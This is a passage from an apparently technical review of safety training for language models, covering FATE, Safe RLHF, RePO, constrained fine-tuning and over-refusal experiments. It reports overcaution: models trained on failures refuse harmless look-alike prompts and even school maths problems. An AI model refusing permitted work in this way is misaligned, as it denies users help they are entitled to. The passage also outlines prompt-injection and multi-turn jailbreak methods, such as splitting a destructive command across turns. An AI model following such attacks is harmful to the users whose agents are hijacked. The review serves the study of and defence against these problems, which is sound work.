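| Full FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% | 81.2% |

Training the model to imitate failed runs made it slightly worse on every measure. Training it on randomly chosen repairs achieved over 60% of FATE's reduction in attack success and about two-thirds of its reduction in harmful compliance. Much of the benefit therefore comes from asking the model to correct itself, with a prompt that tells it to ignore injected instructions and refuse only harmful requests, and the rest comes from the filter.

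Rewarding only safety left attack success almost unchanged, but it cut task success from 39.2% to 28.6% and led to fewer valid refusals of harmful requests. The model still completed more than twice as many tasks under attack as it did before training, presumably because an agent that ignores the attacker is more likely to finish the user's job. An increase in task success over the untrained model therefore doesn't show that a method avoids the drawbacks of a safety-only reward.

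The exact cause of the drop is unclear because the paper describes the same results in different ways. The main text presents the safety-only figures as the result of a change to the reinforcement learning, but an appendix gives the same figures for a method that selects repairs by their security score alone. The figures for training without re-scoring also reappear, labeled as fine-tuning alone on unfiltered repairs. Each pair of descriptions may refer to a single run.

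Some of the differences are also small. Every AgentHarm figure in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests about 64 test requests. The gap in harmful compliance between the safety-only version and full FATE would then be one request.

FATE does not remove the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Giving security more weight lowered attack success to 52.6% and task success to 33.4%. Giving utility more weight raised attack success to 57.8% and task success to 43.8%. Stricter minimums in the filter had much the same effect as more weight on security.

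### The missing comparisons

None of these experiments compares FATE with broad safety training, which would train the same model on safe runs for all the development tasks, including those it already handled well. The "longer ordinary training" baseline cannot serve as this comparison because Yin and colleagues do not specify its data. The results show that FATE preserved harmless tool use in similar environments, but its effect on other abilities is unknown because they did not test mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

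*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the missing baseline matters. It evaluates AgentAlign, a broad method that trains agents on both refusals and harmless tool use. On Qwen3-4B, AgentAlign reduced AgentDojo attack success from 13.4% to 2.7%, but it also reduced success on harmless tasks from 44.3% to 18.6%. On the newer Qwen3.5-4B, attack success barely changed, and success on harmless tasks rose slightly, from 59.8% to 61.9%. Comparing FATE with a single broad baseline on one model could therefore make FATE look much better or worse than it is.

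Broad training can also improve both security and usefulness. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) added simulated injections to general-purpose training examples without checking whether the model would obey them. The preferred response was the model's own answer to the prompt without the injection. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%, while success on harmless tasks rose from 59.8% to 84.5%. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell only from 86.3% to 85.9%. FATE's gains in both safety and task success therefore do not show that training on failures is better than broad training.

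### Correcting only the part that failed

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, leave already-safe behaviour out of the corrective loss. They study attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. For example, a user asks for one function that returns a delete command and another that returns the name of the root directory, then tells the agent to combine and run them.

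To obtain a safe target, the researchers show the same model the whole request at once, which makes the danger easier to recognise. They then check how the model responds when the request is spread over several turns. If it already stops safely, the example adds nothing to the corrective loss. If it decides to refuse but fails to issue the command that ends the run, the loss covers only that command. Otherwise, the loss covers the full target. A separate term limits KL divergence from the original model on harmless runs, so this is a mixed method. Training changes only a small added component that steers the model, while the original weights stay frozen.

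Dai and colleagues trained on file-management tasks and tested on 295 tasks with other tools. For Qwen3.5-9B, attack success fell from 59.0% to 6.1%. The method caused no needless refusals on 50 harmless tasks, though with so few tasks the true rate could still be nearly 6%. On AgentDojo, where the attack comes through tool output rather than the user's request, attack success fell only from 20.7% to 13.1%, while success on harmless tasks rose from 83.5% to 88.7%.

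The source of the targets also mattered. In a smaller test with 30 harmful tasks, no attacks succeeded when the model provided its own targets, 1 succeeded with targets from a larger model in the same family, and 4 and 11 succeeded with targets from two models by other developers. Yin and colleagues also got better results from the model's own repairs than from a stronger model's, though the difference was smaller.

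In their ablations, Dai and colleagues vary the added component, the source of the targets and the loss weights, but not the rule that skips already-safe cases. The low rate of needless refusals could therefore come from that rule, from the training on harmless runs, or from keeping the original weights unchanged.

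## Constrained reinforcement learning: a penalty that acts only on violations

FATE scores each repair with fixed weights on security, usefulness and two other objectives, so a developer must decide in advance how much usefulness to give up for a gain in security. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on harm instead. The model earns reward for helpful answers, and the safety penalty is meant to take effect only when the model exceeds the limit. Whether this counts as failure-only training depends on whether the limit applies to each response or to an average over many responses.

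### The constrained problem and Safe RLHF

The method needs two scores for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$: a reward $R(x,y)$ for helpfulness and a cost $C(x,y)$ for harm, where a positive cost means that the response is unsafe. Ideally, training would solve

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x,y)\le 0\ \text{ for every } x \text{ and } y.$$

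*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models. People labelled answers as safe or unsafe and ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and safety labels. The labels set the boundary between safe and unsafe answers at a cost of zero.

Because it is hard to guarantee the safety of every possible response, Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, requiring $\mathbb{E}[C]\le b$. The Lagrangian method turns this limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called the multiplier. Leaving out the KL term, the problem becomes

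$$\max_\theta\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-b).$$

Training alternates between two updates. The policy takes a step towards higher reward and lower cost, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Then the multiplier moves according to

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k-b),$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $b=0$. An average cost of 2 raises the multiplier to 1.22, and an average cost of 1 at the next step raises it to 1.38. If the average then drops to −3, the multiplier falls to 0.91.

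The multiplier shrinks while the model meets the limit, but it never reaches zero, and it applies to safe responses as well as unsafe ones. At $\lambda=1$, a refusal with a cost of −12 scores two points more than an equally helpful answer with a cost of −10, although both are safe. Safe RLHF therefore keeps rewarding the model for making safe answers safer, which could make the model overcautious.

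Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B. The share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original. In a separate test, the researchers tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the moving multiplier.

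Two other parts of the procedure may have contributed. After the first round, the model handled most of the safety prompts well, so the researchers attacked it themselves and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses, which is a form of failure mining. The loss also included ordinary instruction-following examples, which serve the same purpose as retain data.

### Why the multiplier is hard to control

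A small change in the multiplier can greatly change the best policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives an example with two possible responses. The first has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0, but the safety limit allows the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model already chooses the first response 30% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.05.

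In this problem, the policy that maximises the penalised objective chooses the risky response 76% of the time when $\lambda=0.9$, 30% when $\lambda=1$, and 5% when $\lambda=1.1$. Since the multiplier reacts to costs the model has already incurred, it can easily overshoot, and the policy then swings between too risky and too cautious. A larger $\beta$ would reduce these swings by keeping the policy closer to the reference model.

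Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid the moving multiplier. Their method, SACPO, keeps the limit on the average but splits training into two stages, one for helpfulness and one for safety. This works because the best policy for a combined score has the form

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_R(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g(x,y)\Big),$$

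where $\pi_R$ is the policy already trained for helpfulness and $g$ is a safety score, with higher values for safer responses. A developer can therefore run DPO on helpfulness pairs, make the result the new reference model, and run DPO again on safety pairs with $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. This needs no separate reward or cost model. In theory the order of the stages makes no difference.

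The developer still has to choose $\lambda$, and the right value depends on the model and the data. Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO made Alpaca-7B more helpful and less harmful than Safe RLHF did. They also say that Safe RLHF often makes models overly cautious.

### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

A more basic flaw of limiting the average cost is that safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They give the example of a model that answers two prompts with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe.

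If every safe answer had a cost of −10 and every unsafe one a cost of +5, the model could give unsafe answers to two-thirds of its prompts before the average cost exceeded the limit of zero. Dai and colleagues lowered the limit to −3 after their first round, but with these costs the model could still give unsafe answers to 47% of its prompts.

The problem also arises in real training. Peng and colleagues selected prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF did not make the model safer on these prompts. Near the end of Safe RLHF training, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under the method Peng and colleagues propose.

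Other researchers have tightened the limit in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes HC-RLHF to provide one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of only its average.

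### How RePO penalises only unsafe responses

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), removes the credit for being safer than necessary. It replaces the cost with $\max(C,0)$, which is zero for every safe response:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\max(C(x,y),0)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

In the two-prompt example, the average of $\max(C,0)$ is 2.5, so the penalty stays on until the second answer becomes safe. Each training step works as follows:

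1. Sample a batch of prompts and let the current model answer them.
2. Score each answer with the reward model and the cost model.
3. Put answers with a cost of zero or less in a safe group and the rest in an unsafe group.
4. Train on the safe group for reward alone.
5. Train on the unsafe group for reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and divide the result by $1+\lambda$.
6. Increase $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch average of $\max(C,0)$, up to a fixed maximum.

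Unlike Safe RLHF's multiplier, RePO's $\lambda$ never falls. On Alpaca-7B, it started at 1 and could rise to 15. At 15, the reward term has one-sixteenth as much weight for an unsafe answer as for a safe one, so helpfulness hardly counts once an answer is unsafe.

The algorithm differs from the formula only in applying the cost term to the unsafe group alone, so it never directly raises the probability of a safe answer for being safe. The formula would raise it, because a safe answer would gain from having no penalty when other answers have one.

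The update also compares each cost with a prediction from a second model, called a critic, so an unsafe answer that is less harmful than predicted can become more likely. This effect should fade as training proceeds, because the critic's predicted costs will fall to those typical of safe answers.

RePO's safety signal thus comes entirely from failures, but its helpfulness reward and KL penalty apply to all answers, safe or unsafe. Peng and colleagues also kept a loss on ordinary instruction data, with a weight of 8 for Alpaca-7B and 20 for Llama-3.2-3B. RePO is therefore a mixed method by the definitions used here.

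### RePO's results

The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. The first three columns of figures are based on scores that the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF gave to answers to held-out prompts. The last column gives the share of answers that GPT-4o judged safe on a different set of about 500 prompts.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
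|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, no further training | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no further training | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

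RePO produced the largest share of safe answers on both models without reducing the helpfulness score. Safe RLHF's result on Llama shows the averaging problem, because 23% of its answers were unsafe even though its average cost was well below zero. SACPO increased helpfulness on Llama far more than the other methods did, but it left the model nearly as unsafe as before. The researchers reused the settings that Wachi and colleagues chose for Alpaca, so SACPO's poor safety result may reflect a bad choice of $\lambda$ for Llama more than a flaw in the method.

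The comparison between RePO and Safe RLHF is the experiment in this section that comes closest to directly testing a penalty on violations only. Both methods use the same kind of reward, cost and reinforcement learning, and Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as an ablation of the $\max(C,0)$ term.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The Alpaca experiments used downloaded Safe RLHF and SACPO models instead of training them under matched conditions. The Llama models were all trained for the study, but RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's, which could explain part of RePO's safety gain. Safe RLHF's limit also stayed at zero on Llama, so it is unclear how much of the gap a stricter average limit would have closed.

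The measurements have weaknesses too. The cost model that guided RePO's training also graded its answers, which helps explain why the safe share for Alpaca was 96% by that measure but only 72% when GPT-4o did the grading. But the two figures come from different prompts, so overfitting to the cost model may not explain the whole gap. RePO led on both measures, which makes its advantage more believable than its absolute score.

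Helpfulness scores also came from a reward model, and the researchers did not test mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Both models are small and old by current standards. The results therefore support the claim that RePO reduces unsafe answers but provide little evidence about its safety tax.

### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a penalty that switches off, but they apply it to the average:

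$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\,0\big).$$

Here $d$ is the limit and $\lambda$ is fixed. Training optimizes only the reward when the average cost is at or below $d$, and the full penalty applies when it is higher. This avoids the moving multiplier but not the averaging problem. In Peng and colleagues' example, the average cost of −2.5 is below a limit of zero, so the unsafe answer would incur no penalty.

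Pandit and colleagues chose to limit the average because they expect a separate limit on every response to make training brittle. Their cost model gives each answer a probability of harm between 0 and 1, which restricts how much a very safe answer can offset an unsafe one. But with a limit of 0.5, answers scoring 0.05 and 0.90 would still pass together, because their average is 0.475.

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem. If rewards never exceed $R_{\max}$ in size and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy for the penalised objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. With rewards of up to 5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the guarantee requires $\lambda$ to be at least 50. The proof assumes that the average reward of the best policy within the limit is not negative. Without that assumption, the required $\lambda$ doubles.

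The theorem applies to the exact optimal policy and assumes the cost model's scores are correct. Training may not find that policy, and Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate $\lambda$ by trial and error instead of calculating it from the bound.

The paper's most useful experiment varies the penalty and the cost model separately. The table shows human judgements of answers to prompts from the paper's own evaluation set.

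| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Switches off below the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Switches off below the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the penalty added 6.3 points to the safe share with the old cost model and 18.3 with the new one. The penalty therefore seems to work much better when the cost model is accurate. But the experiment also replaced a moving multiplier with a fixed one, so the gain could come from a more stable or larger penalty rather than from switching the penalty off below the limit.

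The full method did better than Safe RLHF in other tests as well. When people compared 1,172 pairs of answers, its win rate was 59.5% for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, it gave 14 unsafe answers and Safe RLHF gave 98. Its advantage over SACPO was mostly in helpfulness, with a win rate of 60.0%, compared with 51.9% for harmlessness.

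### Limiting the share of examples that get worse

A third kind of limit applies to the number of failures. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses one to preserve a model's safety during fine-tuning on a new task. The method uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, but it addresses the same averaging problem.

For each prompt $x_i$ in a safety dataset, with safe answer $y_i$, they measure how much less likely that answer has become since training began:

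$$\Delta_i=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)-\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

A chance constraint then allows at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples to have $\Delta_i$ above a threshold $\tau$. The main experiments used an $\alpha$ of 5% and a $\tau$ of 0.1, which corresponds to the answer losing about 10% of its original probability.

Counting examples gives no useful gradient, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore use a smoother and stricter condition. With their settings it simplifies to

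$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(10\,\Delta_i,\,0)\le 0.05.$$

This has the same form as RePO's penalty. A safe answer that becomes more likely adds nothing to the penalty, so it cannot offset another safe answer that becomes less likely.

At each step, the method calculates the ordinary fine-tuning update and checks whether it would bring the model too close to the limit or past it. If not, the method applies the update unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The correction draws mainly on examples where the model is getting worse, although the method has to check a broad safety dataset to find them.

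To test this, Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful answers. The table shows the results when the ordinary task was GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model and training | Harmful answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
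| SafeGrad, a competing defence | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning | 78.6% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.4% | 35.5% |
| SafeGrad, a competing defence | 82.4% | 35.8% |
| Chance constraint | 79.4% | 26.8% |

The constraint held harmful answers close to their starting rate, but the models learned much less mathematics. On Qwen-3.5-4B, accuracy rose by about 10 points, compared with 46 under ordinary fine-tuning. The trade-off almost disappeared on an easier task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Harmful answers stayed at 34.0%, compared with 54.6% under ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy reached 95.7%, compared with 97.3%.

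A limit on regressions does not correct a model's existing failures, because a prompt that the model already fails counts as a violation only if its safe answer becomes even less likely. Llama's initial safety training had raised its rate of harmful answers on the test prompts from 55.3% to more than 75%, and the constraint preserved that poor starting point during the task fine-tuning.

The main comparison also omits a method that directly limits the average $\Delta_i$. The results therefore show that the constraint preserves safety, but not how much of the benefit comes from limiting the share of regressions instead of the average $\Delta_i$.

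### When all responses to a prompt score the same

Reinforcement learning that compares responses to the same prompt already skips prompts that the model always handles safely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm of this kind, calculates the advantage of response $i$ as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every response scores the same, only a KL penalty can still affect the update.

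Suppose that safe responses earn 1, unsafe ones earn 0, and the model gives eight responses to a prompt. If one is unsafe, its advantage is −2.65 and each of the seven safe responses gets +0.38. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt drops out. Training on a broad set of prompts with this reward therefore already uses only those where the model sometimes fails. On these prompts, it reinforces safe responses as well as penalising unsafe ones, unlike the negative-only methods in mathematics.

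Leaving out the easy prompts would save the compute used to sample responses to them, but it would barely change the updates until the model began to fail on one of them.

This automatic filtering fails when the reward is a continuous score. Two responses to one prompt might have costs of −12 and −10. Both are safe, but after normalisation their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for costs of −10 and +5, where the second response is unsafe. The update would push as hard to make a safe response safer as to remove an unsafe one. Replacing the cost with $\max(C,0)$ before normalising fixes this, because the first pair's advantages become zero while the second pair's remain +1 and −1.

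If the reward also includes helpfulness, safe responses to a prompt will usually get different scores, so the prompt will still affect the model. Only the safety part of the signal then comes from failures, as in RePO.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

If the penalty is too weak, a violation can still score higher than a refusal. Suppose a harmful answer earns 3 more points of reward than a refusal and has a cost of 1. The harmful answer still scores higher whenever $\lambda$, the weight on the cost, is below 3. RePO therefore raises $\lambda$ for as long as violations continue.

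A strong penalty suppresses useful answers along with harmful ones. When Pandit and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 30, their cost model rated every response safe, but many responses became much less helpful. With values between 3 and 10, many jailbreak responses remained unsafe.

Very large penalties can also make training unstable. *BSO* analyses a version of DPO that subtracts a constant from the reward of any unsafe response. In theory, an infinitely large constant would enforce strict safety, but in practice a large one makes the gradients explode or vanish. The paper recommends using a moderate constant, swapping the two responses when the preferred one is unsafe, as SafeDPO does, and removing pairs in which both are unsafe.

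### Errors near the boundary

With $\max(C,0)$, a response counts as a failure only if its cost is above zero, so errors in the cost model matter most near zero. Lowering the cost below zero doesn't reduce the penalty, so a model that earns more reward for riskier answers will tend to produce answers with costs just below zero. Small errors in the cost model would then leave many unsafe answers unpenalized.

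A safety margin would help. For example, a developer could penalise $\max(C+3,0)$, so that an answer needs a cost of −3 or less to avoid the penalty. But this would also penalise some safe answers and bring back a little of the pressure towards overcaution that RePO removes.

Reports disagree on how accurate the available cost models are. Dai and colleagues report that their Safe RLHF cost model classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test answers correctly, depending on the training round. When Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples, it caught all 534 unsafe answers but flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. Their own model, trained on the same data, wrongly flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones.

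The difference is too large to be chance. The cost model Peng and colleagues used also rated 96% of RePO's answers safe, which would be unlikely if it flagged nearly everything. The most likely explanation is that the teams used different versions of the model or different thresholds. If so, Pandit and colleagues' ablation may overstate how much their new cost model improved on the old one.

Pandit and colleagues identify a plausible source of false alarms. When people compare two safe answers and say which is more harmful, training on this ranking raises the cost of the one they choose, possibly above zero, even though it is labeled safe. Five answers to a prompt provide five labels but ten comparisons, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. A cost model trained only on labels avoids this problem but does not learn which of two unsafe answers is worse.

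### What happens once violations stop

When a batch contains no unsafe answers, RePO trains only for helpfulness, apart from the KL penalty and the ordinary instruction data. If the most helpful answer to a risky prompt is harmful, the reward will gradually push the model back towards it. The safety signal returns only when the model gives an unsafe answer and the cost model detects it. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an unsafe answer would appear about once every eight batches of 128 answers.

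RePO can then apply its full penalty because its $\lambda$ never falls. Safe RLHF responds more slowly because its multiplier has been shrinking while the average cost was below the limit. Certifiable Safe RLHF also keeps its penalty weight, but applies it only once the average cost exceeds the limit, when unsafe answers may already be common.

Peng and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, which is too short to show whether violations would return in a longer run. A developer can reduce the risk of a relapse by continuing to sample risky prompts after the model seems to handle them well, and by adding new attacks as Dai and colleagues did. Those prompts produce no safety gradient while the model answers them well, but without them a relapse would go undetected during training.

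## Effects on harmless requests and unrelated domains

Among harmless requests, a model trained on its failures is most likely to refuse those that resemble attacks. Gupta and colleagues tested such requests in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* and found that training on failures alone made their models refuse most of them.

### Training on the hardest failures

The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request as role play, a hypothetical question or the like. The collection also contains harmless look-alikes, which use the same disguises for an innocent request. Gupta and colleagues' search of 5,000 jailbreaks had left 2,388 usable failures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each paired with one of the model's own safe answers, picked at random. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of the model on five sets:

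- Hard: the 1,194 prompts with the highest failure rates, all above about 9%.
- Random: a random half of the 2,388 prompts.
- Control: 1,194 ordinary harmless prompts with the model's own answers.
- Hard-Mixed: the Hard prompts, alternating one for one with harmless look-alikes and helpful answers from the model.
- Random-Mixed: the Random prompts, alternating with the same look-alikes.

Hard and Random are both strict failure-only training, and differ only in which failures they use. The table shows the results on held-out prompts.

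| Training | Attack success | Refusal of harmless look-alikes | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Hard training removed about four-fifths of the successful attacks, but the model then refused most look-alikes and nearly a third of plain harmless prompts. In the Control run, fine-tuning on harmless prompts alone raised refusals of look-alikes by 10 points. Hard training raised them by 61 points, so most of the increase came from training on the failures.

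Over-refusal is a bigger problem than it looks from the percentages, because most users are not attackers. If 1,000 of every 100,000 requests were jailbreaks like these and the rest were plain harmless requests, Hard training would prevent 94 harmful answers but refuse about 27,000 additional harmless requests. Hard-Mixed would prevent 64 and refuse about 9,700 additional harmless requests.

The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became even more cautious. Hard training cut attack success from 20.1% to 1.1%, but raised refusal of look-alikes from 14.3% to 90.0% and of plain harmless prompts from 5.1% to 55.1%. With Hard-Mixed, the three rates after training were 3.4%, 66.2% and 19.0%.

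### Why the model refuses look-alikes

Every training example in the Hard set pairs a prompt that looks like a jailbreak with a safe answer, which is often a refusal. The examples therefore fit the rule "refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak" as well as they fit "refuse harmful requests". This ambiguity can cause over-refusal even if every label is correct, and wrong labels can also cause it.

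Xue and colleagues tested the explanation by removing only the harm from training prompts. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, became one about getting documents from a filing cabinet legally. Before training, a version of Llama 3 without its usual safeguards refused 3.6% of these cleaned prompts. After training only on the harmful originals paired with refusals, it refused all of them. When harmless examples had 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71%.

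The researchers did not select these training prompts based on whether the model failed on them. But the untrained model answered more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in each of three benchmarks, so it would probably have failed on most of the training prompts too.

The wording of the safe answers also matters. Many begin with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explain the danger. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones, and varied which parts of the safe answers they kept. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

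| Safe answers in the training data | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39% | 2% |
| Neutral opening and explanation | 44% | 4% |
| Fifteen varied refusals and explanation | 55% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Even the neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!", led to many false refusals, apparently because any fixed opening gives the model a single response to associate with alarming words. In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to answers to requests containing the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%. When they attached the refusal to a different word, the model still answered at least 88% of them.

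Gupta and colleagues chose each target at random from the model's safe answers. They might have reduced over-refusal without extra prompts by instead choosing answers that explain the specific danger and dropping the stock opening. They did not test this, and the benefit could be smaller for a model that already learned a standard refusal in earlier training.

### Mixing in harmless look-alikes

Training on harmless look-alikes paired with helpful answers weakens the link between a prompt's form and refusal. On Llama-3-8B, adding them to the Hard set cut refusal of held-out look-alikes from 83.8% to 49.0%, while attack success rose by three percentage points. The model still refused more than twice as many look-alikes as it did before fine-tuning.

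The safety gain also shrank on WildGuardMix, a separate collection of prompts. Attacks there succeeded 3.2% of the time before training, 0.3% after Hard training and 2.9% after Hard-Mixed. Random-Mixed raised the rate to 4.4%. Both mixed runs had lower rates than a Control run of the same length, which reached 5.0%, but neither improved much on the original model. The 3B model benefited more, with its rate falling from 6.5% to 1.8% after Hard-Mixed and 3.8% after Random-Mixed.

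Whether to use the hardest failures depends on which error matters more. On the 8B model, attack success was 2.8 points lower with Hard-Mixed than with Random-Mixed, but the refusal rate on look-alikes was 19 points higher. On the 3B model, the differences were 3.4 and 14 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts push the model towards aggressive refusal, while a mixture of easy and hard ones teaches finer distinctions. Both choices may instead lie on one trade-off curve, in which case adding more look-alikes to the Hard set would give much the same result as Random-Mixed. Testing this would require several ratios, and the study used only one.

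Xue and colleagues show that the choice of harmless training data can matter much more than the amount. They trained the Llama 3 variant on harmful prompts paired with refusals, plus either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 harmless prompts made from the harmful ones. The table gives refusal rates on ordinary chat requests (Koala), school maths problems (GSM8K) and harmless but alarming prompts (OR-Bench), followed by the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the model answered.

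| Harmless training data | Koala | GSM8K | OR-Bench | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| General instructions | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Matched prompts | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

A 96% refusal rate on school maths problems is extreme, and the model refused none of them when it was trained on the same general data with reinforcement learning. It still refused 98% of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with 57% when the harmless data were matched. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the exact rates are less certain than the large differences between them.

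The harmless prompts have to match the harmful ones closely to limit refusals of harmless requests. When Xue and colleagues rewrote the 248 prompts more loosely, allowing each to lose one detail, refusal of Koala requests rose from 21% to 55%. The model also answered fewer harmful requests, 3.5% instead of 8.0%. But close matches teach the model to answer prompts that are almost the same as harmful ones, so it sometimes answers the harmful ones too.

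### Whether failure-only training is to blame

Gupta and colleagues' results do not show that failure-only training causes more over-refusal than broad safety training, because all their runs used only prompts on which the model failed. Even Random, the run closest to broad training, had this restriction. A broad run would draw on all 5,000 jailbreaks, including the 2,607 that never produced a harmful answer in the sample. Those prompts have the same format and would also be paired with safe answers, so a model trained on the full set might over-refuse just as much. Training on an ordinary safety dataset taught Xue and colleagues' models to refuse harmless requests, which supports this possibility.

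In practice, broad datasets often include harmless requests too. If one of them caused less over-refusal than the Hard set, the harmless requests might be the reason. A fair comparison would therefore add the same harmless look-alikes to both sets.

The study also didn't test mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so it is unknown whether the safety training reduced these abilities. Both models belong to the Llama 3 family. The judges that selected the training prompts also scored the attacks. Each model was tested only on the answer it produces by always picking the most likely next token, so a model that fails on one sampled answer in 20 could still pass.

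### Spread from one topic to others

Training on prompts that don't resemble jailbreaks can also cause over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. They trained it on about 40,000 manipulative prompts, paired with refusals that the model itself wrote under added instructions. They did not choose the prompts based on whether the model had failed on them, but the original model refused only 9.5% of similar test prompts, so it failed on most of those under this policy.

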